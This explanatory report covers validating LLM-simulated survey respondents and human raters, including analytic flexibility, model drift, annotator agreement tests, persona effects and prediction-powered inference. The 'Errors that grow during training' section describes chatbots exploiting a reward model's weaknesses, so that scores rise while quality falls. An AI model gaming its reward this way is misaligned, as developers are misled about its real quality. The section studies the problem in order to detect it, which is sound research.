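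Some settings affect one statistic much more than another. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues ran their European survey at three temperatures and found almost no change in the average or spread of the answers. But *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) found that raising the temperature above the default made the correlations between questionnaires less accurate for all three models tested, although each correlation came from only 40 respondents. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports little difference from small changes to its instruction to answer consistently. When *Plausible but Not Valid* changed the survey's language from Lithuanian to English, the average answer moved by only 0.26 points on the response scale.

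Changing the model usually matters more. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models survey questions without giving them profiles. On party preference, the models' total variation distance from the human answers ranged from 0.27 to 0.72. The model with the smallest distance on that question had the third largest on immigration, so a single question would have been a poor basis for choosing a model.

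### What 252 configurations did to one small study

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on these choices. Its first study covered 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other compared their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

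Cummins then had language models simulate the same 85 people. He used nine models, each at either two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures. The prompt contained either extensive demographic information, only age and gender, or nothing about the person. The model answered all the questions at once, one scale at a time, or one question at a time. Together these choices made 252 configurations.

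He scored each configuration on whether it ranked people correctly, whether it got the distribution of scores right, and whether the two scales correlated as they did among humans. The distances below are Wasserstein distances, computed after rescaling each scale to run from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Human data | Synthetic samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's real scores, just world | – | −0.24 to 0.40 |
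| Correlation with people's real scores, gut feelings | – | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from human scores, just world | 0.05 between random halves | Average 0.19; middle 95% from 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Distance from human scores, gut feelings | 0.03 between random halves | Average 0.07; middle 95% from 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

A researcher could therefore have concluded that belief in a just world goes with a preference for European Americans, with the opposite preference, or that the two are unrelated. The average across configurations was 0.21, close to the human figure, but a researcher who ran only one wouldn't have known that.

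A configuration's success on one criterion was a poor guide to its success on another. Configurations that matched the distribution on one scale were not significantly better at matching it on the other. Configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales. The one exception was that configurations with better rankings on the just-world scale also tended to match the distribution on that scale better. More demographic information generally improved the ranking, but even the best rankings were weak.

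Cummins ran each configuration only once, so he couldn't measure how much results vary between identical runs. Randomness in the sampling can't explain most of the spread, though, because correlations still ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the configurations with a temperature of zero. The human benchmark was also small, at 85 people. When he repeatedly split them into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the synthetic correlations differed from the human one (0.26).

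A good score can be misleading. The configuration that most often beat the human halves used GPT-5 nano with no demographic information and a separate call for each scale. Every synthetic respondent therefore received the same prompts, and nothing connected a respondent's answers on one scale with those on the other. Any correlation between the scales must have arisen by chance, yet this configuration was closer than a human half in 89% of the splits.

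### Repeating a well-known result

In his second study, Cummins revisited the third study by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 predicted one of a person's survey answers from the others. He used 500 of the original respondents, four newer models and 66 configurations. Some configurations kept the original interview format, while others presented the person's answers as a narrative or a list. Half of the configurations left out the openly political information.

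For each configuration, Cummins calculated Cramér's V for every pair of questions and correlated these values with those from the human data. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 sample. A researcher who tested only one configuration could have confirmed or rejected the original finding, depending on which one they chose.

That range covers only the 53 configurations that gave usable answers to every question. Some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. After Cummins removed those three questions, he could analyse all 66 configurations, and the range widened to between 0.01 and 0.86.

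The winning score of 0.84 is also somewhat suspect. The highest correlation among configurations with at least 100 complete respondents was 0.78, so the winner must have had fewer than 100. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, a setting at which some models in the first study produced nonsense. Its Cramér's V values differed from the human ones by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 for the original GPT-3 sample in Cummins's calculation (Argyle and colleagues had reported 0.026). None of the new configurations did as well as the original by that measure.

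The full range may overstate the danger somewhat, since a careful researcher would avoid some of the worst settings, but no simple rule would have picked out the good configurations in advance. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones, and five of the ten best configurations used less information about the person. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full profiles did best in the second study, but in the first it had been among the worst third at reproducing the correlation between the scales.

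### Picking the best of many configurations

Trying many configurations is sensible because some are better than others. But if a researcher chooses the configuration with the highest score on a test and reports that same score, it will usually be too high, because it reflects luck with those particular questions as well as the configuration's quality.

Suppose configurations have a true average error of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between them. Because each test uses only a few questions, the measured error differs from the true one by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve and chance affects each configuration separately, the results will on average be as follows:

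| Configurations tried | Winner's reported error | Winner's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 7.7 |

Trying 100 configurations reduces the true error by 2.3 points, but the researcher will report an error less than half the true one. The gap between the two is smaller when the configurations fail on the same questions.

Selective reporting has already happened in a related field. Messing cites Singh and colleagues, who found that a developer tested 27 private versions of the model Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published only the highest score. He also cites Baumann and colleagues, who analyzed studies that use models to label texts and found that a dishonest researcher could have reversed the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects by deliberately choosing the model and prompt. An honest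 researcher can create a milder version of the same problem by revising her prompt until the results look right and then forgetting the earlier attempts.

Cummins recommends that researchers preregister the purpose of the synthetic sample, the human benchmark, the measure of success and, if possible, the full list of plausible configurations. They should then report every result. A specification curve shows all the results in one chart, sorted from lowest to highest, with the choices that produced each one. The report should also include configurations that produced refusals or unusable answers, because leaving them out overstates how well the method works.

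To find out how good the winning configuration is, the researcher has to test it on data that wasn't used to choose it. Cummins did this by randomly splitting the human respondents in half. In the first study, the configuration that won in one half reproduced the correlation between the scales to within 0.003. In the other half, it gave a correlation of −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. In the second study, which had far more people, the winner's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

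Splitting the respondents checks whether the configuration will work for similar people answering the same questions. A company that plans to ask new questions should split the questions instead. With 60 benchmark questions on varied topics, it could use 30 to choose a configuration and then test that configuration once on the other 30. Related questions should stay in the same half.

### When the model changes or disappears

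The developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it at will, as *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) warns. Some model names point to the newest version. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera give the example of GPT-5.5-chat-latest, which OpenAI updates without changing the name. A researcher who uses such a name in January and again in June may be comparing two different models without knowing it.

Bisbee and colleagues found in 2023 that the same prompt gave noticeably different answers three months later. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months and found that the labels varied enough to affect statistical significance in later analyses. A version of the open model Llama that they ran on their own computer varied less than human coders did, while the other models varied more. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that this compared several models with a single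 pool of coders, and that several pools might also have differed from one another.

A pinned model version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, protects against silent updates for as long as the developer offers it. With open weights, the researcher can keep a copy and run it after the developer stops offering the model, but even this doesn't guarantee the same output. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) recorded the exact versions of its open models, yet the scores changed after an update to the computer's graphics hardware setup in February 2026. Keeping the weights also doesn't keep the model's knowledge of public opinion up to date.

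A useful archive contains:

- the exact model version and the dates of use
- every prompt as sent, including the profiles
- the temperature, reasoning effort and other settings
- the raw outputs, before any cleaning
- the code that cleaned and analysed them
- for a local model, the weights and details of the software and hardware

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that problems with recording versions had become more common since 2023. It recommends running at least one open model alongside any closed one. If the closed model becomes unavailable, others can still repeat part of the study.

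The raw outputs are particularly valuable once a model is no longer available. OpenAI has retired the original GPT-3, but Cummins could still recalculate its performance because Argyle and colleagues' synthetic answers were still available. But saved answers can't show how the model would have answered a new question, so a company that depends on a retired model has to validate its replacement.

Arti-"fickle" Intelligence recommends validation every time a social scientist uses a language model. When nothing has visibly changed, a simple form of validation is to rerun a fixed set of old questions before each new survey. Narrow limits for this check will often produce false warnings. If a researcher reruns 20 questions and treats any share more than two standard deviations from its original average as a warning, there is about a 61% chance of at least one warning even if the model hasn't changed.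 With a limit of three standard deviations, the chance falls to about 5%. Passing the check shows only that the model still behaves as it did before, so any error in the original sample will still be there.

The researcher needs to compare the answers with human data again if this check fails, if the model version changes, or if a change to the prompt, profiles or cleaning rules shifts the answers. She also needs to do so for a new population or topic. After a version change, she should also check that her temporal holdout is still newer than the model.

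When a simulated survey tracks opinion over time and switches to a new model version, researchers should run both the old and new versions for at least one round. If the old version puts support at 46% in March and the new one puts it at 52% in April, researchers can't tell whether opinion changed or the new version just gives higher figures. If they also run the new version on the March survey and it gives 51%, the change of model accounts for most of the apparent rise.

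### When the models agree and people don't

When several models give the same answer, their agreement may not be independent evidence that the answer is right. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, tested this with a survey of 420 software developers and other technology workers in Silicon Valley. The survey asked 25 closed questions about ethics, politics and work, many of which apparently nobody had asked such a group before. They then asked five models to produce 420 completed questionnaires each, but dropped one, DeepSeek, from the analysis because it often repeated its answers word for word.

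The remaining models got the demographics and the balance of political views about right, but they did not reproduce the survey's surprising results. Among the real developers, 74% said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with only about 30% of the synthetic ones. The real political centrists were the least concerned about technology's effects on society, whereas the models portrayed centrists as sensible moderates. The models' answers were generally closer to one another's than to the human ones, and anyone who had seen only the synthetic data might have taken that agreement as confirmation that the answers were accurate.

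The working draft doesn't establish how strong that agreement was. It says that about 30% of each model's developers would build the feature, but elsewhere that the models' answers on ethics varied dramatically. It also says in one place that at most 50% of any model's synthetic developers thought a chief executive's views shape a company's products, and in another that at least 75% of every model's did. The method probably encouraged conventional answers too. Miklian and colleagues chose, in reply to a question from ChatGPT, to have the answers follow likely patterns rather than be random. They also didn't give the models profiles of real respondents, so digital twins might have done better.

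Models can agree because they share the same mistake. They train on much of the same text, and telling them to imitate people may make their answers even more similar. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared models' answers to 1,310 questions from 44 questionnaires. The typical variance was about 61% lower when the prompt told the models to simulate humans than when it was neutral.

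Suppose five models estimate the same share, with errors that each have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8 with one another. The five estimates will have a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points around their own average, so the models will seem to agree fairly well. But the error of that average will still have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 4.5 if the errors were independent. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make the same point about labelling texts, where combining models helps when they make different mistakes but adds little when they fail on the same texts.

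Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Pew's two models predicted opposite majority opinions among Republicans about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., so at least one model had to be wrong, and Pew could have known that without interviewing anyone.

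## Testing simulated raters before they replace human raters in AI training

Errors in a synthetic survey sample end up in a report that someone can still check, but when a simulated rater is wrong, a developer trains a chatbot on its errors. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever earns high scores, so if the rater slightly overvalues long replies, the chatbot will learn to write long replies. The developer therefore has to check the trained chatbot as well as the rater's labels.

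Ratings also differ from survey answers because they concern particular texts. A simulated rater that calls 30% of replies unsafe, just as people do, is useless if it picks the wrong 30%, so testers have to compare its ratings with people's on each text. Several people usually rate each text, which shows where they disagree. In DICES-350, a dataset on chatbot safety, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). Some of their disagreement may reflect different values, but some is error, which a simulated rater should not reproduce. For example, the paper found raters who had judged the whole conversation when the task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply.

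### The alternative annotator test

Researchers often validate a simulated rater by counting how often it agrees with the majority of human raters. A score of 75% is hard to interpret, because individual people don't always agree with the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each human rater in turn:

1. At least three people rate the same texts. Between 50 and 100 texts are usually enough.
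2. Leave one person out. For each text, check whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining raters. If they do equally well, it's a tie.
3. Calculate the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person (ρ_model) and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (ρ_person).
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_model > ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the cost of human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
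5. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people the model beats. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose three crowd workers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a model each choose the better reply in the same 100 pairs. The three workers agree on 55 pairs, and the model chooses the other reply on 8 of these. Ana disagrees with the other two workers on 10 pairs, Ben on 15 and Chloe on 20. The model chooses the majority's reply on 4 of the 10 pairs where Ana disagrees, 10 of Ben's 15 and 14 of Chloe's 20.

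Leaving Ana out means comparing her and the model against Ben and Chloe. She is closer to them on the 8 pairs where the model disagrees with all three raters, and the model is closer on the 4 pairs where it agrees with Ben and Chloe but she doesn't. The other 88 pairs are ties. Her lead is therefore (8 − 4)/100 = 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.035. With ε at 0.1, t is (0.04 − 0.1)/0.035, or about −1.7.

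| Person left out | Person closer | Model closer | Person's lead | p-value | Threshold | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 8 | 14 | −0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Ben | 8 | 10 | −0.02 | 0.003 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.027 | No |

The thresholds come from the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins. With m tests, the threshold for the i-th smallest p-value is

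(i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

The researcher finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and the model wins that comparison and all those with smaller p-values. Ana's p-value would have been significant on its own, but it exceeds her threshold. The model beats two of the three people, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes.

The model passes only because of the cost allowance, ε. With ε at 0.05, it would beat none of the human raters. Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data, where almost every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and almost all failed with one below 0.05. Researchers should therefore fix ε in advance and also report the winning rate for other values. They should be especially careful with the larger allowance for experts, because mistakes in work that needs an expert may be expensive too.

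Ties can also help a poor model pass. In one set, the experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave that score would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts with rarer ratings.

The test covered six models from 2024 and ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. But none passed on MT-Bench when given plain instructions and no examples. In MT-Bench, experts compare chatbots' replies, which is the task most similar to producing preference labels.

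### When different people rate each text

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to rate many of the same texts, but preference labels often come from a large pool of people who rate a few texts each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings of each text, replaces one with the model's rating, and measures how much this changes the agreement among the three. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By default, the model may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.28, disagreement is 0.72, so alpha can fall by 0.072, to about 0.21. The test repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the texts and ratings, and the model passes if the increase in disagreement stays within the limit in at least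 95% of them.

Researchers tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 47%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the prompts using the same data.

Whether a model passed depended heavily on the task. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbots' replies, including Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33. On judging how persuasive a text was, including it lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.06, and no model passed. A developer can't assume that a model that passed on helpfulness will pass on persuasiveness.

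Passing the test means little if people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Four of their datasets, on preferences between generated images, web pages, videos and voices, had an alpha of 0.12 or less. Neither test can detect errors that people and the model share. If both rate confident wrong answers above hesitant correct ones, the model will pass easily, and only texts with known correct answers will reveal the error.

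### Why the majority can be the wrong target

Calderon and colleagues prove that when researchers measure agreement by exact matches, the model that would score highest on their test always gives the majority's answer. Such a model would make a mild preference, like the one for the polite letter to the landlord, look unanimous.

The majority can also come mostly from one group. Suppose 70 of 100 raters come from a group in which 20% consider a reply unsafe, and 30 come from a group in which 80% do. Then 62 of the 100 raters consider the reply safe, but only 6 of the 30 in the smaller group do. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the other group was much larger, even if the model made fewer errors than the human raters.

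They also ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups in DICES-350. Of the four models that passed when all raters were pooled, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. These failures were narrow, and even a good model could easily fail one of 13 tests by chance, so they are weak evidence of a serious mismatch. But they show that passing for the whole pool doesn't guarantee passing for each group.

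In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed with the standard prompt, including the model made the ratings more consistent. This is an improvement if there is a right answer and the human raters are careless, but if they have different tastes, including the model may hide a real difference. Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of the test that also fails a model for raising agreement too much, but it needs many more texts. In simulations, a model exactly as reliable as the human raters passed only 36% of the time with 200 texts and 52% with 300.

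The rating form can also hide disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a rater may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable but have to pick one. Suppose 20% of people accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. If three quarters of those who accept both choose "not toxic", the form will record 30% for "toxic", although 60% consider that answer reasonable.

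A model that accepts only "toxic" 30% of the time and only "not toxic" 70% of the time would match people's answers on the form perfectly but miss all the ambiguity. Another model might accept exactly the answers people accept, yet look 30 points off because it chooses "toxic" whenever it accepts both. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on the toxicity of online comments and found that the usual validation methods could select a model that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. A simple remedy is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

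### Testing the whole distribution for each text and group

When disagreement among raters matters, the model should reproduce the share of a group's raters who gave each rating to each text. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this on tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They read the probabilities of the five possible ratings directly from each model. The table shows their example of a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies, which four men and four women rated from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The model is Llama 70B, and the figures are in per cent.

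| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Model as a man | 12 | 46 | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Women | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Model as a woman | 84 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model without a persona | 0 | 7 | 40 | 52 | 1 |

The men and women gave the same average rating, 2.5, but the women were much more divided. The model's ratings are off by 0.35 steps in Wasserstein distance when it simulates a man and by 1.30 steps when it simulates a woman. When simulating a woman, it also gives almost no weight to the top rating, which one of the four women chose.

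Four raters are too few to judge the model on a single text. If a group's ratings were spread evenly over the scale, even a perfect prediction would be about 0.7 steps from the ratings of four random members. Averaging over many texts doesn't remove this gap. The gap is larger for groups with fewer raters per text, so the model can seem to misrepresent a minority just because few of its members took part. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore checked their group comparisons with equally sparse human data and with a measure that uses only the most common rating.

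Another solution is to subtract the expected noise. Let Pₖ be the share of a group's n raters who gave rating k or lower, and Qₖ the model's share. Then calculate

D = Σ [ (Pₖ − Qₖ)² − Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)/(n − 1) ], summed over every rating but the last.

For a perfect model, D averages zero over many texts, however many raters there are, as long as each text has at least two raters from the group. D can be negative for a single text.

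The researcher calculates the average D for each group and bootstraps the texts to estimate its uncertainty. She should compare the result with those from the same model without a persona and from the ratings of people outside the group. If outsiders' ratings predict the group's ratings better than the persona does, she would do better to use the human ratings she already has.

### What is known about raters with personas

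Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on 7,210 texts rated by 971 people. When given no persona, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. The difference in how closely they matched White and Black raters averaged 0.36 steps on the five-point scale for base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 0.19 steps for models also trained to follow instructions. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

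Adding a demographic persona to the instruction-trained models had little effect on average because its effects on different groups cancelled out. It generally moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. Personas that combined two characteristics made this worse. A developer who adds personas to represent minorities better could therefore represent them worse. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently, although the larger models in the study were also affected. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which used five datasets with records of who rated each text, also warns that listing more attributes can reduce agreement with human raters.

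Part of the reason may be that demographics explain little of the disagreement. In DICES-350, Omar and colleagues report agreement (alpha) of 0.20 for the whole pool and 0.14 to 0.25 for the 13 groups, with an average of 0.19. If men and women, or Black and White raters, had very different standards, people would agree more within their own group than across the pool, but on average they don't. Combinations of characteristics might explain more. The topic matters too. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that most conversations in the DICES datasets did not polarise raters, whereas many comments in two datasets on toxicity and hate speech did.

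A dataset's design limits what it can be used to test. DICES-990, a larger relative of DICES-350, has 990 conversations, 173 raters from the United States and India, and an average of 72 responses per question, according to *SimBench* (2025). That is enough to estimate how ratings of one conversation are distributed in each country. In PRISM, people from many countries rated replies in their own conversations with chatbots. PRISM is useful for studying individuals' preferences, but because each person had a different conversation, it can't show how a group would rate the same reply.

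People's own earlier ratings or stated values seem to predict their judgments better than demographic labels do. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found this, one by Orlikowski and colleagues and one by Sorensen and colleagues. Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on past ratings. These findings make fine-tuning on individuals more promising than using personas, but it requires ratings from each person the developer wants to simulate. A developer who wants to simulate new people has to leave some people out of the training data entirely and test the model on them. Leaving out only some of each person's ratings tests only whether the model can imitate raters it has already seen.

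### Comparing what the labels produce

A simulated rater can match human labels well and still train a worse chatbot, because the few errors it makes may all push in the same direction. The most direct test is to use both kinds of label for their intended purpose:

1. Collect human and simulated labels for the same pairs of replies.
2. Train one reward model on each set of labels, with everything else the same.
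3. Compare both reward models with the judgments of new people on new prompts.
4. Train one chatbot with each reward model and save several versions of each along the way.
5. Have new people compare the two chatbots' replies without knowing which is which.

Step 3 should use the reward models' probabilities as well as their choices, to detect exaggerated preferences. Training a third reward model on labels from a second group of people also helps. If the two models trained on human labels differ from each other as much as they differ from the one trained on simulated labels, the choice of rater hardly matters.

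Step 5 needs a margin. Suppose the developer would accept the simulated labels if the chatbot trained on them won at least 45% of comparisons. If the two chatbots are equally good, she needs about 620 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that the win rate is at least 45%. She may also want to repeat the test with equal budgets instead of equal numbers of labels, since the practical choice may be between 2,000 human labels and 100,000 simulated ones.

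Replacing the people in step 5 with models would make the test circular. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a chatbot before and after training, using both kinds of judge:

| Majority verdict | Trained version better | Tie | Trained version worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

Excluding ties, the model raters chose the trained version 83% of the time, and the human raters chose it 85% of the time. The models were right about which version was better, but they called too few ties. The test was small and used non-expert raters, so the exact figures could easily change.

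### Errors that grow during training

The score of the best-scoring reply among many tends to overstate its quality, just as the score of the best of many configurations does. If true quality and the reward model's random error each have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring of 16 replies will, on average, score 2.5 above the mean but be only 1.25 better in true quality. With 100 replies, the top one will score about 3.5 above the mean and be about 1.8 better.

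Quality still rises in this example because the errors are random. When errors follow a pattern, a chatbot can learn to exploit it and get worse while its scores improve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained chatbots using small language models as raters and tracked the chatbots' quality with a separate reference rating. With one trained rater, which reasoned before answering, the chatbot's reference rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the chatbot at its peak would beat the later version about 85% of the time. At the same point in training, a chatbot that used an untrained version of the same rater had a reference rating of 542.

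A developer who compared only the final chatbots would prefer the untrained rater, but she would prefer the trained one if she compared each chatbot's best version, so she should save several versions and have people compare them. The paper also found that the rater with the highest accuracy on a fixed set of texts wasn't necessarily the best one to train with. A fixed test contains only replies that earlier chatbots wrote, while training produces new kinds of reply, including ones that exploit the rater's weaknesses. The developer should also collect fresh human labels on the replies that score highest late in training.

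### Raters that favour their own family, and tests they may have seen

A simulated rater may prefer replies from its own model family. This matters in training because developers often use a rater related to the chatbot. To test for it, the researcher compares the model's ratings with people's, separately for each family:

Bias = (model − human, own family) − (model − human, other families)

Subtracting the human ratings is essential because one model family may really write better replies. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) made this kind of check. Its simulated rater gave GPT outputs an average of 3.85, against 3.52 from people, and Claude outputs 3.56, against 3.40. It rated both higher than people did, but the gap was 0.17 points larger for GPT.

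That difference could reflect a preference for GPT's style rather than self-preference, so the researcher should repeat the check with raters from several model families. If GPT and Claude raters both overrate GPT's replies by the same amount, the cause is probably style. If each overrates its own, self-preference is more likely. She should also show every pair in both orders, since models often favour one position. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a widely used prompt that tells the model to ignore the order and length of the replies, but she still needs to test whether it does.

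If a simulated rater was trained on the same preference pairs used to test it, its agreement with people may partly reflect memorization. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for MT-Bench. Many public pairs are already used for training. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models trained on 80,000 pairs from public sources, on 15 million pairs from public forums, and on 2.4 million pairs with a mixture of human and AI labels. Some "human" preferences also come from models, so agreement with them shows only that one model agrees with another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that most preference benchmarks have synthetic or automatic labels, and for that reason it adds a private test with human judgments. Collecting new labels from people on new replies avoids both problems.

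### The case for simulated raters

The main argument for simulated raters has always been that they cost less than human raters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces the practice to 2022, when researchers first trained a reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Dividing the labels this way still makes sense if a model is better at one kind of judgment than another.

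There is also good evidence that some models are consistent and accurate raters. One of the datasets used by Omar and colleagues, a set of labelled photographs, has known correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the researchers' test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So where a right answer exists, the test can identify a model that is as good as a human rater.

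*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared models' preferences with human choices on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. When Llama 3.1 405B scored each reply separately, it agreed with people 79% of the time on summaries, 74% on helpfulness and 82% on harmlessness. When it compared the two replies directly, agreement fell to 73%, 68% and 60%. Much of a simulated rater's apparent weakness may come from how the developer asks for the label, which is easy to change.

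Scale can also help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people and models selected preference data together. The resulting reward models agreed with human judgments on the private test 71.0% to 81.2% of the time, and the larger models did better. A chatbot trained with one of them averaged 38.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 31.6 for an older reward model. The agreement with people is stronger evidence, though, because those benchmarks mostly use language models as judges.

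A model might estimate a group's opinion better than a few members of the group could. Three randomly chosen raters give an estimate with a standard error of up to 29 percentage points for the share of their group who find a text toxic. Where the error is that large, a model with a typical error of 15 points would be more accurate. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) sets up a fair comparison, in which at least 50 members of the relevant group rate each of 120 comments and other people guess what that group would say. But over thousands of texts, the errors of three random raters largely cancel out, while a model that consistently underestimates how many people in a group take offence will pass that error on to the reward model.

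## Correcting synthetic answers with a small human sample

A researcher who can interview a few hundred people about her research question can use their answers to measure the model's error on that question, then remove the error from the synthetic estimate. This approach, called statistical calibration, gives a sound estimate even when the model is bad. It saves more interviews when the model predicts individual people's answers well.

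### Measuring the error and removing it

Suppose a company has profiles of 10,500 customers and wants to know how many would pay for faster delivery. It picks 500 of them at random and asks them. It also generates a synthetic answer for every customer. Of the 500, 52% say yes, but 71% of their synthetic answers are yes, so the model overstates demand by 19 points. Among the other 10,000 customers, 70% of the synthetic answers are yes. The corrected estimate is 70 − 19 = 51%.

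If Y is a person's real answer and f(X) is the synthetic answer for profile X, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ f(X), summed over the N people not interviewed, + (1/n) × Σ (Y − f(X)), summed over the n people interviewed.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain why it is unbiased. The true average splits into two parts:

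E[Y] = E[f(X)] + E[Y − f(X)]

The synthetic average estimates the first part, and the average gap estimates the second. Any model error enters the two parts with opposite signs and cancels. If the model answered "yes" for every customer, the estimate would be 100 − 48 = 52%, the same as from the interviews alone.

This estimate is unbiased, but it can still be imprecise. Its variance is Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n. If the synthetic and real answers have the same variance, σ², and ρ is the correlation between a person's real and synthetic answers, then Var(Y − f) = 2σ²(1 − ρ). When ρ is below 0.5, this is more than σ², and the company would have gotten a more precise estimate from the human answers alone.

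*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the synthetic answers a weight, λ:

estimate = average Y + λ × (average f among the N − average f among the n)

At λ = 0 the company ignores the model, and at λ = 1 it gets the plain version. The best weight is λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)), which gives a variance of

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)).

Dividing n by the second bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of interviews that would be equally precise without a model. For 500 interviews and 10,000 further synthetic answers, it is as follows (the middle column assumes that real and synthetic answers vary equally):

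| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size, λ = 1 | Effective sample size, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 270 | 505 |
| 0.3 | 345 | 547 |
| 0.5 | 476 | 656 |
| 0.7 | 769 | 938 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 2,188 |

Generating more synthetic answers hardly helps. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, an unlimited number would raise the effective sample size only from 656 to 667. Chen, Guo and Li's rule of thumb is that unlimited synthetic answers reduce the number of interviews needed by a fraction of about ρ², so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of them.

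In practice the researcher has to estimate λ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that the corrected estimate stays exactly unbiased if she chooses λ independently of the human answers. She can come close by choosing λ on one half of her respondents, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that if she uses the same people to choose λ and to calculate the variance, the standard calculation always indicates a gain in precision, even if the synthetic answers are random noise. This false gain is negligible with 500 people, but with 20, random answers would appear to remove about 5% of the variance.

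### What makes a model useful for this

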